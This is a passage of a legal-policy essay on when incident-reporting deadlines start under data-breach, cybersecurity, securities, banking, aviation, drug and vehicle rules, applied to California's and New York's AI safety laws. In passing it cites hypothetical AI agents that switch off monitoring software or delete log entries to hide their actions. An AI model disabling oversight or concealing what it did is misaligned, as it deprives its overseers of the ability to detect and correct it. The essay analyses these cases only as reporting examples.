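Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has adapted its existing reports instead of creating new ones. It tells banks and other reporting bodies to file when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises a suspicion, whether in their own dealings or in a customer's conduct. A bank that suspects the face on a video call is fake can report it without knowing which model produced the image. The authority can also pick out the AI-related reports later. But the suspicion concerns a crime committed with AI, so the authority may learn little from the reports about faults in the models.

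Using an existing reporting system is quick, because firms already know whom to tell and how. But as Schwab and colleagues observe, its trigger was designed for another problem. Even a serious AI failure may not have to be reported if it involves no suspicious transaction, service outage or leak of personal data. Korea's general AI law has no reporting channel of its own. A draft notice for operators of the most powerful models, out for consultation in the summer of 2026, may fill part of the gap.

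## Reporting on discovery: cyberattacks and data breaches

An intruder in a computer network tries to leave no trace and may go unnoticed for months, whereas patients who fall ill after taking a drug may complain to its maker. A deadline that ran from the break-in would often expire before the victim knew anything was wrong. Most cybersecurity and data-breach laws therefore count from the victim's "discovery" or "awareness", though neither word has a settled meaning.

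### Two senses of discovery

Suppose an engineer at a clinic finds an unfamiliar program on a server on Monday. On Thursday she learns that the program has been copying patients' records, which makes the episode a reportable breach. The clinic could be said to have discovered the breach on Monday, when she found part of it, or on Thursday, when the clinic knew that the law covered the event. If the deadline runs from discovery of the event, it can start before anyone knows there is something to report, but if it runs from discovery that the event is reportable, the start can be delayed until lawyers have finished their review.

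California's AI law starts its 15-day deadline from "discovering the critical safety incident", which fits either sense. The best argument for the earlier date is the next paragraph of the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, which applies the 24-hour emergency rule when a developer "discovers that" an incident poses an imminent risk. The drafters evidently knew how to refer to discovering a conclusion, but in the 15-day rule they referred only to discovering the incident. The statute also lets a developer amend its report when it discovers more information, so a first report can be incomplete.

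On the other side, the report must explain why the incident qualifies, which a developer can't do until it has decided that it does. The developer has 15 days to decide, so this objection isn't decisive. The earlier example of the stolen model weights is harder, because the theft becomes a critical safety incident only when someone is injured months later. If knowing of the theft were enough to start the clock, the 15 days would begin on the day of the injury, which the developer might not hear about for weeks.

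When California courts decide whether someone has sued too late, they often count from the date of "discovery". In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that time starts to run when a person suspects, or should suspect, that wrongdoing caused her injury. A regulator could cite that case to argue that the reporting clock should start early. But the case concerns how long an injured person may wait before suing, and a court might well refuse to apply it to a firm's duty to report on itself.

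On the most sensible reading, the 15 days start when the developer knows the facts that make the event a critical safety incident, even if its lawyers have not yet applied the definition. In the hypothetical case of the agent that switched off monitoring software, that would be around day 10, four days after the firm confirmed the outage and 30 days before its formal finding.

### Europe: "a reasonable degree of certainty"

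The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the loss or exposure of personal data, whether through a hack or a mislaid laptop. The organisation responsible for the data, called the controller, must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible. It does not have to if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, says in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2022) that a controller is "aware" once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a first warning, the controller may briefly investigate whether a breach happened, and the 72 hours don't run during this investigation. But a controller that realises it has lost an unencrypted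 USB stick is aware at once, even though it may never learn whether anyone read the data.

The investigation before the deadline is therefore narrow. The controller can find out afterwards who was responsible, how many people the breach affected and how badly. Under the Board's separate guidelines on worked examples, a controller need not complete its risk assessment before notifying. The law firm Wyrick Robbins warns clients in *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* that they probably can't gain time by investigating first.

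The weak point is that the Board does not define "short" in hours. In *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, Tavares asked how long a short period was, and whether a controller had to produce evidence of when it became aware or could just state the date.

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services, requires firms to report in stages. A firm must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report within a month of that notification. If a firm becomes aware at 9 a.m. on 1 June, the warning is due by 9 a.m. on 2 June and the notification by 9 a.m. on 4 June. If it submits the notification on 4 June, the final report is due by 4 July.

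The early warning need only state whether the firm suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Even in the final report, the root cause need only be the likely one. A firm that hasn't yet settled the cause must still meet all of these deadlines.

An incident can be significant because it *could* cause severe disruption, even if it hasn't yet. For cloud providers, data centres and some other digital firms, a 2024 Commission regulation adopts the Board's test, except that the firm must be reasonably certain, after an initial assessment, that a *significant* incident has occurred. A GDPR controller has to know only that personal data has been compromised, while a cloud provider under NIS2 also has to know that the incident is serious enough to report. NIS2's 24-hour window can therefore open later than the GDPR's 72-hour window, although it is much shorter.

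### The United States: diligence and reasonable belief

The US health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, require hospitals and insurers to notify affected patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering a breach. When the Department of Health and Human Services issued the breach rule in 2009, it explained that this period starts when the organisation first knows of the incident, even if it is not yet clear whether the incident meets the definition of a breach. The organisation therefore has to complete its investigation within the 60 days.

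Because the rule includes constructive knowledge, the period can also start before anyone knows of the incident. Suppose a nurse looks up a neighbour's medical record on 1 March. A routine audit on 31 March would have caught her, but the hospital skips it and learns of the breach from a complaint in September. If a regulator finds that a diligent hospital would have done the audit, the deadline passed on 30 May.

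The department has enforced the time limit. In 2017 the hospital group Presence Health paid $475,000 in the first settlement over late notification under these rules. It had discovered in October 2013 that paper operating-room schedules with details of 836 patients were missing, and it told the department 101 days later, although the loss did not need three months of forensic work to explain.

The newest US law in this field, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), will give firms in critical sectors 72 hours to report a covered incident, starting when they reasonably believe it has occurred. They will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The 2024 proposal from the cybersecurity agency CISA allows a preliminary analysis, which CISA expected to take "hours, not days". CISA also expected technical experts to do the analysis, so a firm couldn't gain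 time by waiting for its executives to meet.

Specialists often blur the difference between these triggers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025) describes CIRCIA's 72 hours as running from "discovering" an incident. A client relying on that summary might start counting from the first alert, which is safe, or wait until the investigation ends and risk reporting late.

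| Rule | What starts the deadline | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Reasonable certainty that an incident has compromised personal data | 72 hours |
| NIS2, for cloud providers and similar firms | Reasonable certainty that a significant incident has occurred | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification |
| HIPAA, notice to patients | The day the organisation knew of the incident or would have known with reasonable diligence | 60 days at most |
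| CIRCIA, not yet in force | Reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours |

HIPAA's early clock start is tolerable because its reporting window is long. A hospital can spend three weeks finding out whether a breach occurred and still have more than a month left to report it. A 72-hour window with the same starting point would force firms to report many events that turn out not to be breaches.

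### Two sets of rules in flux

CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule on CIRCIA's reporting duty and sent a draft to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The draft was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

The government has not published the draft, according to the law firm Wiley in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. CISA consulted firms again at town halls in June, and *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) treats those meetings as a guide to what may change. The trigger itself should stay the same, because Congress wrote the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief standard into the Act. CISA has more freedom to decide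 which firms and incidents the rule covers.

In Europe, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and to require notification only of breaches likely to cause a *high* risk to people. The EU's data protection authorities supported both changes, according to Clifford Chance's *EDPB and EDPS opine on bold changes* (2026). Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. They want each country to run its own entry point for reports instead of the single EU portal the Commission wanted, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, so the 72-hour rule still applies. The proposal would not change the NIS2 deadlines, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR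 Breach Deadline* (2026).

The extra 24 hours may matter less than a change in sentence structure. The present GDPR requires notice of a breach within 72 hours of awareness "of it", where "it" plainly means the breach, and then exempts breaches unlikely to cause a risk. The June draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) instead requires notice of a breach "likely to result in a high risk" within 96 hours of awareness of "it".

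Under this wording, a controller could argue that the deadline starts only once it has assessed the risk and knows that the breach is *high-risk*. If a company confirms on Monday that a thief has copied a customer file, and on Friday that the file contained medical details, it could claim to have been aware only since Friday. Nothing suggests that the drafters intended this. A sentence stating that awareness of the breach itself starts the deadline would prevent the argument.

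### Whose knowledge counts

A company knows things only through people, so the law has to decide whose knowledge to attribute to it, which lawyers call imputing knowledge. Under the general US law of agency, a firm is treated as knowing what its employees and other agents know if the information is relevant to their work, except when they are acting against the firm. HIPAA's rule is broader and covers the knowledge of any member of the workforce, so if a hospital receptionist notices a breach, the hospital has discovered it. The rule excludes the person who committed the breach. Otherwise, a nurse who improperly looked up a neighbour's records would start the deadline by doing so.

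The EDPB's guidelines are less clear. Rasle (2022), in *Public consultation on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, complained that they don't specify whether a company counts as aware of a breach when any employee knows or only when senior management does. He wrote that staff at some companies put off telling their bosses because they mistakenly believed this would keep the 72 hours from starting. That is one person's account, but regulators have dealt with similar delays.

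In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority announced a €475,000 fine against the travel site Booking.com for reporting a breach 22 days late. Criminals had tricked hotel staff into revealing their logins. The authority counted from 13 January 2019, by which time a hotel had alerted Booking.com. The company argued that it became aware only in early February, after its security team had investigated. The authority rejected that date, which made the company responsible for how quickly the staff who dealt with hotels passed warnings to those who handled breaches.

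Under HIPAA, when a supplier discovers a breach, its knowledge counts as the hospital's if the supplier is legally the hospital's agent, which depends largely on how much control the hospital has over the work. Otherwise the hospital's deadline starts when the supplier tells it. The GDPR requires a supplier that handles data on a controller's behalf, called a processor, to report breaches to the controller without undue delay. Under the EDPB's guidelines, the controller normally counts as aware once the processor has told it.

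Ireland's Data Protection Commission considered how far that approach extends in a December 2020 decision against Twitter. A bug in Twitter's Android app had made some users' protected tweets public when they changed the email address on their account. The bug affected at least 88,726 people in Europe. The controller was Twitter's Dublin company, and its American parent, Twitter Inc., acted as its processor.

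| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2018 | Twitter Inc. receives a report of the bug through its programme for outside researchers |
| 3 January 2019 | Twitter Inc. assesses the bug as a potential personal data breach |
| 4 January | Staff open an incident ticket but fail to add the data protection officer |
| 7 January | The Dublin company learns of the breach |
| 8 January | The Dublin company notifies the Irish regulator |

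The Dublin company said it became aware on 7 January and reported a day later. The regulator found that it should have been aware by 3 January at the latest, which made the report due on 6 January. Twitter blamed the delay on staffing over the Christmas holidays. The parent had failed to follow the group's own procedure, but the regulator did not let the Dublin company, as controller, use that failure as an excuse. It fined the company €450,000, partly for keeping records too poor to show whether it had complied.

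The decision in effect applies constructive knowledge, although the GDPR's reporting article never mentions it. This is hard to reconcile with the guideline that a controller becomes aware when its processor tells it. The regulator's reasoning is convincing for two companies in the same group, since a firm could otherwise delay its deadlines by dividing itself into subsidiaries. It is less convincing when an unrelated supplier hides a breach from a controller with sound procedures.

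AI developers also rely on outsiders. Contractors may read flagged conversations, and a partner may build or run safety tests, as in the Anthropic incidents described earlier. The reporting provisions in California's and New York's laws don't address whether a contractor's knowledge counts as the developer's. If courts followed the Irish approach, they would treat a developer as aware from the date a working procedure would have delivered the contractor's warning. A regulator would need both parties' records to establish that date.

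### Does an unread flag make a developer aware?

Automated monitors watch far more of a model's activity than people can. The statutes don't specify whether a developer counts as knowing about an event that meets the definition of a critical safety incident if a monitor flags it but nobody reads the flag for a month.

The ordinary meaning of the words favours the developer. People discover things and learn facts, and the knowledge that agency law imputes to a company is that of its human agents. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had made contracts at absurd prices while nobody was watching. Singapore's Court of Appeal decided what the trader knew by looking at the state of mind of the person who had written its program. On that approach, the relevant person for a monitor would be the engineer who built it, who knows what kind of behaviour it looks for but not that the behaviour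 has occurred.

A more practical objection is the number of false alarms. If every flag started a reporting deadline, Anthropic's search of its transcripts for further security incidents would have started 9.2 million deadlines. A developer could avoid most of them by making its monitor less sensitive, but that would make everyone less safe.

The argument for counting a monitor's flag as awareness is that developers install monitors because people can't read everything, and may cite them to regulators as a safeguard. It is hard to accept that a developer is unaware of what its own monitor flags. If a firm became aware only when a person read the flag, the firms with the fewest reviewers would have the latest deadlines.

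Unlike a smoke alarm, a modern monitor such as a language model that reviews transcripts can write that an agent deleted three log entries and give reasons to believe the agent meant to hide something. If a junior analyst had written the same paragraph in an email that nobody read, HIPAA would treat the firm as having discovered the incident, because the analyst knew about it. Unlike the monitor, however, the analyst could also phone someone to report it.

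Some monitors act without waiting for a person, for example by blocking a command or shutting down an agent. Such an action does not by itself prove that the firm knew enough to report. Blocking a harmless command does little harm, so a sensible developer sets its system to block on weak evidence. An automatic step that is disruptive and rare, such as cutting off a large customer, is better evidence that the system had detected something serious.

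In other industries, an unread complaint on a drug company's website or a crash signal from a car can start a reporting deadline, but a flag from a bank's software does not. The difference makes sense because a patient's complaint or a crash signal usually concerns a real event, while most payments that bank software flags are innocent. An AI monitor's routine flags are like the bank's, but its most severe ones may be closer to a crash signal.

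New York's and Illinois's belief triggers probably exclude unread flags, just as they exclude unopened logs. California's "discovering" probably excludes them too, though a regulator could point to *Jolly* and argue that the developer should have looked. Under a better rule, a flag that the firm's own system ranks as most severe would count as read after a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours.

Suppose such a flag appears at 6 p.m. on a Friday and contains enough to establish a reasonable belief, but nobody reads it until 9 a.m. on Monday. A 72-hour deadline that ran from the flag would expire at 6 p.m. that Monday, leaving the firm nine hours to prepare the report, while one that ran from the reading would expire at 9 a.m. on Thursday. Under the 24-hour rule, the report would be due at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, even if nobody had opened the flag. The firm could respond by ranking fewer flags as severe,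 so a regulator would have to check samples of the lower-ranked ones.

A rule of this kind would help only with flags that nobody reads. OpenAI's on-call staff did read the 27 June alert, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and concluded that the test could continue.

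## Reporting on determination: listed companies, banks and manufacturers

Under a determination trigger, the June alert would not have started a deadline for OpenAI, because its staff had not concluded that a reportable incident had occurred. US law uses this trigger for listed companies, banks, and the makers of aircraft, cars and experimental drugs.

### Who decides, and on what question

The firm makes the determination, but few rules specify who within it must do so. Form 8-K, on which US listed companies announce important events between their regular reports, specifies this for some events but not others. For assets that have lost value (Item 2.06), the conclusion must come from the board, a board committee or an authorised officer. Item 1.05, on cyber incidents, refers only to the company, which can leave the decision to its lawyers, an executive or a committee.

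None of the rules below requires a vote or a signed finding for a determination. Suppose a finance chief writes in an email on Tuesday that a hack is plainly material, and the company's disclosure committee agrees on Friday. The company will want to count from Friday, but if the finance chief had authority to make the decision, a regulator could fairly count from Tuesday, since otherwise a company could gain time by convening its committee late. The same email from a junior analyst would probably not start the clock.

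The rules differ more in the question the firm has to answer.

| Rule | What the firm determines | Time to report after that | Limit on the time taken to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The cyber incident is material to investors | 4 business days | No "unreasonable delay" after discovery |
| Federal bank rule | The incident has materially disrupted the bank, or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours | A "reasonable amount of time", but only in the regulators' explanation |
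| New York financial cyber rule | A reportable cybersecurity incident has occurred | 72 hours | None stated |
| Aircraft makers, 14 CFR 21.3 | A fault in the product led to a listed event, or could | 24 hours | None stated |
| Drug trials, 21 CFR 312.32 | The event is serious, unexpected and suspected | 15 days | Prompt review of safety information |
| Vehicle defects | The defect is related to safety | 5 working days | None in days, but a court may ask when the maker should have decided |

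A bank can determine whether an incident is reportable by looking at its effects, such as customers being unable to reach their money, without knowing the cause. An aircraft maker has to trace a fire or an engine failure to something it built. The AI laws in New York and California call for a determination more like the aircraft maker's, because three of their four categories of incident require a causal link to harm.

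### Listed companies: when is a hack material?

The SEC (2023), the US securities regulator, adopted Item 1.05 to give investors current information about material cyber incidents. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. *Cybersecurity Disclosure* (Gerding, 2023) explains that a company must file within four business days of determining that an incident is material. Gerding ran the SEC division that oversees company filings at the time. The clock starts at determination rather than discovery because the SEC accepted that most companies could not judge materiality on the day they found an incident, according to the law firm Debevoise (2024).

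The rule requires companies to make the determination "without unreasonable delay after discovery of the incident", so that they cannot deliberate indefinitely. The SEC had proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable", but softened the wording after companies objected that it would force them to decide before they knew enough.

The agency gave two examples of unreasonable delay. In one, a board committee is responsible for the decision and the company deliberately postpones the committee's meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene. In the other, a company changes its procedures during an incident to cause delay, for example by extending the deadline for assessing severity or changing which incidents staff must report to management.

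Suppose a company finds an intruder on Monday 1 June. Its committee meets on Wednesday 10 June and concludes that the incident is material, so the filing is due four business days later, on Tuesday 16 June. If the committee could have met on 10 June but the chair postponed the meeting until 24 June to wait for a bond sale to finish, the filing would be due on 30 June. The company could meet that deadline and still have broken the rule, because it had delayed the determination.

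Both examples compare the company with its own normal practice. A company that follows its usual procedures has good evidence that it acted in good faith, even if those procedures are slow. But the SEC added that an unfinished investigation does not excuse a company from deciding whether an incident is material. A company that knows a thief has taken its most valuable data may be able to call the incident material before it learns how the thief got in.

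A company can officially postpone the filing itself only if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would threaten national security or public safety. AT&T did so in 2024 after learning in April that somebody had copied customers' call records. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and the company filed in July.

### What the filings can show about timing

Companies have filed faster than the rule requires. *Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends* (Morrison, 2025) summarises the law firm Paul Hastings' analysis of 75 filings that 48 companies made between December 2023 and October 2024. They made 32% of the filings within four days of *detecting* the incident and another 46% within five to eight days. Among the 26 companies that had reported an incident under Item 1.05 by February 2025, the median time from detection to disclosure was 4.5 business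 days. The average was 7.88 because a few companies took much longer.

These figures are less reassuring than they look because they leave out the companies that matter most to the argument about delay. A company that spends six months deciding, or decides wrongly that a hack is immaterial, doesn't appear in the data unless it eventually files. Nobody can calculate what share of material incidents companies report promptly without knowing how many occurred.

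Bloomberg Law's *Companies Take Conservative Approach to New SEC Rules* found that most of the first Item 1.05 filings contained no determination that the incident was material, and that half came within four business days of the attack. Hewlett Packard Enterprise was the slowest to file, at 32 business days, but it told investors that it had not found the incident material, so the four-day period had never started. Bloomberg Law suggested that if the SEC took no action, other companies might treat 32 days as acceptable.

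In May 2024 Gerding asked companies to reserve Item 1.05 for incidents they had found material, so that investors could recognize them. For other incidents, he pointed companies to Item 8.01, which is voluntary and has no deadline. Many took the advice. Between April 2024 and early 2025, 26 companies used the voluntary item for cyber incidents and 15 used the mandatory one, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025). Upbound Group, which rents out furniture and appliances, used the voluntary item in 2026. It called its incidents "not material" based on the facts it had at the time and promised to reassess them, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a filings-data vendor's guide.

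Even the mandatory filings often contain little detail. In the Paul Hastings analysis, fewer than 10% of companies specified the material impact of the incident. A company that doesn't yet have the required information can leave it out and amend the filing within four business days of determining it.

The rule may not last. In April 2026 five banking and securities trade groups asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 or narrow it sharply (Gharia, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*, 2026). They want the same relief for foreign companies listed in the United States, which furnish similar disclosures on another form (SIFMA, *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). The industry argues, among other things, that early public disclosure can help criminals. In November 2023, weeks before the rule took effect, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that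 its victim, the software firm MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack. Companies were still filing under Item 1.05 after the trade groups' request. River Financial Corp did so on 25 June 2026 and then amended the filing three times. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a repeal.

### Banks: why "believes" became "determines"

Since May 2022, US banks have had to tell their federal regulator about a serious computer failure within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. The regulators had first proposed starting the clock when a bank believed that one had occurred. *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2021) explains why they dropped that trigger. The OCC is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

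Under the proposal, a bank would have had 36 hours to report from when it "believed in good faith" that a reportable incident had occurred. Most of the 35 comments the agencies received supported the proposal overall, but commenters disagreed about this phrase. Some thought it too vague and asked for either a determination or a "reasonable basis to conclude" instead. Others liked it because it protected a bank that honestly but mistakenly decided an incident wasn't serious. One of them warned that a reasonable-belief test would invite second-guessing of decisions banks had made quickly and without all the facts.

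The agencies agreed that good-faith belief was "too subjective and imprecise" and switched to determination. A determination is easier to date than a belief, but it is just as much the bank's own judgment. A reasonable-basis test would have been more objective because it depends on the evidence.

The agencies also raised the threshold for reporting. The proposal covered incidents that "could" materially disrupt a bank. To exclude harms that were merely possible, the final rule covers only incidents that have done so or are "reasonably likely to". The agencies also dropped violations of a bank's internal policies from the proposal and required actual harm to a computer system or its data. These changes probably did more to cut needless reports than the change of trigger did.

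The agencies expected a bank to take a "reasonable amount of time" to make its determination after becoming aware of a problem, and gave the example of an incident outside business hours. Suppose a failed software upgrade locks customers out of their accounts at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. At 8 a.m. the technicians still can't say when service will return, and the head of operations decides that the incident is reportable. The bank has until 8 p.m. on Sunday. The deadline would be the same if a hacker had caused the outage, because the rule covers incidents from any cause.

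The notice can be a phone call or an email. A bank need only say that a reportable incident has occurred, although the agencies expected it to share what it knew. The agencies said they generally would not act against a bank that reported by mistake, and they encouraged any bank in doubt to contact them. Several commenters wanted 72 hours, but the agencies thought 36 hours was enough for a notice that required no analysis. They encouraged banks that provide critical services to the whole sector to keep giving same-day notice.

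If the failure is at a bank's supplier, the supplier and the bank each make a determination. The supplier must tell affected banks as soon as possible once it determines that an incident has materially disrupted its service to them for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to. Each bank then determines whether the incident is serious enough to report, and has 36 hours to notify its regulator once it determines that it is. Many AI services have the same structure, with one firm's model inside another firm's product. If a rule for AI incidents copied this arrangement, the regulator would have to wait for both firms' determinations.

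### New York's other determination rule

New York's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the RAISE Act, has enforced a determination trigger since 2017. Its cybersecurity regulation for banks, insurers and other financial firms originally required a report within "72 hours from a determination that a cybersecurity event has occurred", as quoted by the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC. The RAISE Act's determination clause is so similar that its drafters may well have borrowed the wording.

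The department amended the regulation in 2023. The 72 hours still run from the firm's determination, but the rule now expressly covers incidents at the firm's affiliates and suppliers. An incident is reportable if the firm has to notify another government body, if it is reasonably likely to do material harm to a material part of the firm's operations, or if an attacker has deployed ransomware in a material part of the firm's systems. The firm must keep its report up to date. If it pays a ransom, a separate 24-hour deadline runs from the payment (an occurrence trigger).

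One case suggests how the department treats a firm that stops investigating too soon. In March 2019 an intruder got into the mailbox of an employee at Residential Mortgage Services, a lender. The firm's IT staff established that the intruder had not gone beyond that mailbox, then stopped investigating. They did not check whether the mailbox contained customers' private data, even though the firm's duty to notify anyone depended on this. The department learned of the incident during an examination in 2020 and treated the failure to report it as a violation. In 2021 the firm agreed to pay $1.5 million for this and other failings.

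On a literal reading, the lender had a defence, because it seems never to have determined that the event was reportable. The department evidently didn't think a firm could use its own failure to investigate as a defence. But the case was settled, so no court ruled on the point. The penalty also covered other violations, so it's impossible to say how much of it was for the missing report.

### Aircraft makers and drug trials

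Aircraft manufacturers have the shortest deadline. Under 14 CFR 21.3, a manufacturer must tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 24 hours of determining that a failure or defect in its product has led to one of 13 kinds of event, such as an engine failure or a fire caused by faulty equipment. It must also report a defect that it determines *could* lead to one. It doesn't have to report if it determines that bad maintenance or misuse was the cause.

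Letting a manufacturer finish its causal analysis before it reports would be dangerous if nobody else had to report the event. In aviation somebody else usually must, because airlines have to notify accident investigators immediately of serious events, whatever the cause. The manufacturer does not have to repeat a report that the investigators or the FAA already have. Its later report adds a judgement about the product to what the authorities know about the event. California's and New York's AI laws put no equivalent duty on the businesses that use a developer's models.

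Defects that haven't yet caused an event are less well covered, since the airline may not know about them. In 2017 Boeing engineers found that an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft. A company review concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety, and Boeing did not tell the FAA until about 13 months later, after the Lion Air crash in October 2018. The reporting rule may not have covered this fault. But under any determination trigger, the reporting clock never starts if a firm sincerely decides that a problem isn't serious.

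The US rule for drug trials, 21 CFR 312.32, has a second deadline besides the 15 days from the sponsor's determination. The sponsor must report an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction within seven days of first receiving the information.

Suppose a sponsor learns on 1 June that a healthy volunteer in a trial has severe liver damage, and its doctors conclude on 20 June that the drug may be responsible. If the volunteer's life was never in danger, the report is due on 5 July. But if the volunteer died, the report is due on 8 June, 12 days before the doctors reached their conclusion. After a death, the sponsor therefore has a week to judge whether there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. The stricter rule makes sense because other people in the trial may still be taking the drug. New York's AI law makes a similar exception by counting its 24-hour deadline from discovery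 when lives are in imminent danger.

### Can a firm avoid the duty by not deciding?

US vehicle-safety law has the most developed answer. The statute, as published by govinfo, requires a manufacturer to notify the government and vehicle owners if it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect is related to safety. NHTSA's *General Motors Consent Order* (2014) gives the deadline as five working days after the defect "has been determined to be safety related". Read literally, these rules don't require a manufacturer to report a defect if it never makes that decision.

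The government challenged that reading in a case about General Motors' 1980 "X-cars", of which the company sold about 1.1 million. Drivers complained that the rear wheels locked too early under braking, which can send a car into a skid. The government sued in August 1983, alleging that GM had known of a defect and failed to report it. GM asked the court to dismiss the case, but Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson refused in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 1983). He held that a manufacturer can't escape its obligations "by the expedient of declining" to reach its own conclusion about whether a defect affects safety.

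The reasoning rests on Congress's purpose in passing the law, which was to reduce deaths and injuries on the road. If the duty depended entirely on the manufacturer's own conclusion, a company with damning test results could avoid a recall by cancelling the meeting at which its engineers would discuss them, and it would be better off than a company that considered the evidence and reported. The words "in good faith" also support a duty that doesn't depend entirely on the manufacturer's conclusion, since a company that avoids a conclusion to save money isn't acting in good faith.

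After the trial, the judge restated the principle more broadly in a footnote to *United States v. General Motors Corp* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 1987). He wrote that the duty arises whether the manufacturer "actually determined, or it should have determined," that its vehicles have a safety defect. This creates a constructive *determination*, similar to constructive knowledge but about a conclusion instead of a fact. Lawyers advise manufacturers accordingly. The law firm Honigman's *Part I Navigating NHTSA* describes an affirmative duty to decide based on the available information and recommends regularly screening warranty claims and complaints.

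GM nevertheless won the case. The government's evidence looked strong, and included reports from GM's test drivers in 1978 of wheels locking early. GM's president had said he did not want to start production with a problem that might require refitting cars. A task force of about 20 people then studied the brakes and unanimously recommended going ahead. But after 113 days in court and testimony from 33 witnesses, the judge found that the government had not proved that the cars were defective, so there was no proven defect that GM should have determined. The D.C. Circuit upheld the result in *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988).

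The principle is therefore well known but has limited support in case law. The 1983 ruling only allowed the case to continue, and the 1987 footnote did not affect who won. Even with the principle in place, GM failed to disclose a deadly ignition-switch defect between spring 2012 and February 2014, which is the subject of the Justice Department's *United States v. General Motors Company*.

### Would the ruling carry over to the RAISE Act?

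A New York court could adopt the same reasoning, since the RAISE Act is also a safety law and its stated purpose is to inform the authorities promptly. A developer that declined to classify an incident to avoid reporting it would defeat that purpose, just as a car maker that did the same would defeat the purpose of vehicle safety law.

There are also good arguments that "determination" in the RAISE Act means an actual decision. A federal trial judge's reading of a car-safety law doesn't bind New York's courts, and the RAISE Act has no "good faith" wording. Courts also tend to read a law narrowly when breaking it brings a penalty. More importantly, the New York legislature added the reasonable-belief trigger in the same sentence, which already covers a firm that has the facts and won't draw the conclusion. A court might infer that "determination" doesn't have to cover that firm too.

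The General Motors principle adds almost nothing if the earlier of New York's two dates governs, but it would be the main protection against delay if a court held that the later date governs. In the invented case of the agent that switched off monitoring software, suppose the court found that a competent firm would have finished its review by day 20, not day 40. The report would then be due on day 23 instead of day 43.

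The principle should not apply to facts that the firm never learned. GM had its test reports, and the question was what it should have concluded from them. A regulator might go further and argue that a developer should have investigated, found the facts and then made a determination. But the RAISE Act's belief trigger covers only facts that the developer has learned, and a court would be wary of using the neighbouring clause to remove that limit. Judging by the mortgage lender's case, the Department of Financial Services could be less cautious than a court.

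The regulator would also face the same problem of proof as the government did in the X-car trial. Before a court could consider whether a developer should have determined that a critical safety incident had occurred, the state would have to prove that one had. For an incident in the deception category, it would have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which may be harder than showing that a car's brakes are faulty. Test reports containing engineers' worried comments would not be enough.

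### The case for waiting

The main argument for a determination trigger is that it filters out false alarms. The bank regulators made their changes partly to reduce unnecessary notices, and they estimated that the rule would produce only about 150 a year. An office with a few dozen staff can read that many properly. But much of the reason the number is so low is the narrow definition of a reportable incident, which a regulator could combine with an earlier trigger. A determination trigger may also fail to keep the number of reports low, since cancer trial sponsors reported based on their own determination and still produced a flood of reports.

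Starting the clock at determination also lets the people handling an emergency concentrate on it. Four of the commenters on the bank proposal opposed it, contending among other things that it might impede banks' response to incidents. One suggested that the 36 hours should start only after a bank had both confirmed the incident and taken urgent measures to end the threat. A small team trying to shut down a runaway agent would have less time to do so if it also had to work out the wording of a report with lawyers. But the time a report takes depends mostly on what it must contain. A two-minute phone call of the kind the bank rule allows would hardly distract anyone, even on the first day.

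A report that follows a determination also carries more information, because readers learn from it that someone with authority has looked at the evidence and considers the incident serious. The SEC advised companies to keep immaterial incidents out of Item 1.05 to preserve that distinction. If companies used the same item for every intrusion, investors would have to work out which ones mattered, and would probably stop paying attention.

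This argument is strongest for public announcements. A false alarm on Form 8-K can lower a company's share price and hurt investors who sell before the correction, and the company can't undo those sales. A false alarm to a regulator does much less harm, because an official can note that the firm was mistaken and close the file. Reports under the AI laws go to government offices, so lawmakers have less reason than the SEC to wait for a firm's conclusion. The bank regulators had less reason too. They had promised to tolerate mistaken notices and asked for no more than a phone call, so they could have kept an earlier trigger without burdening the banks much.

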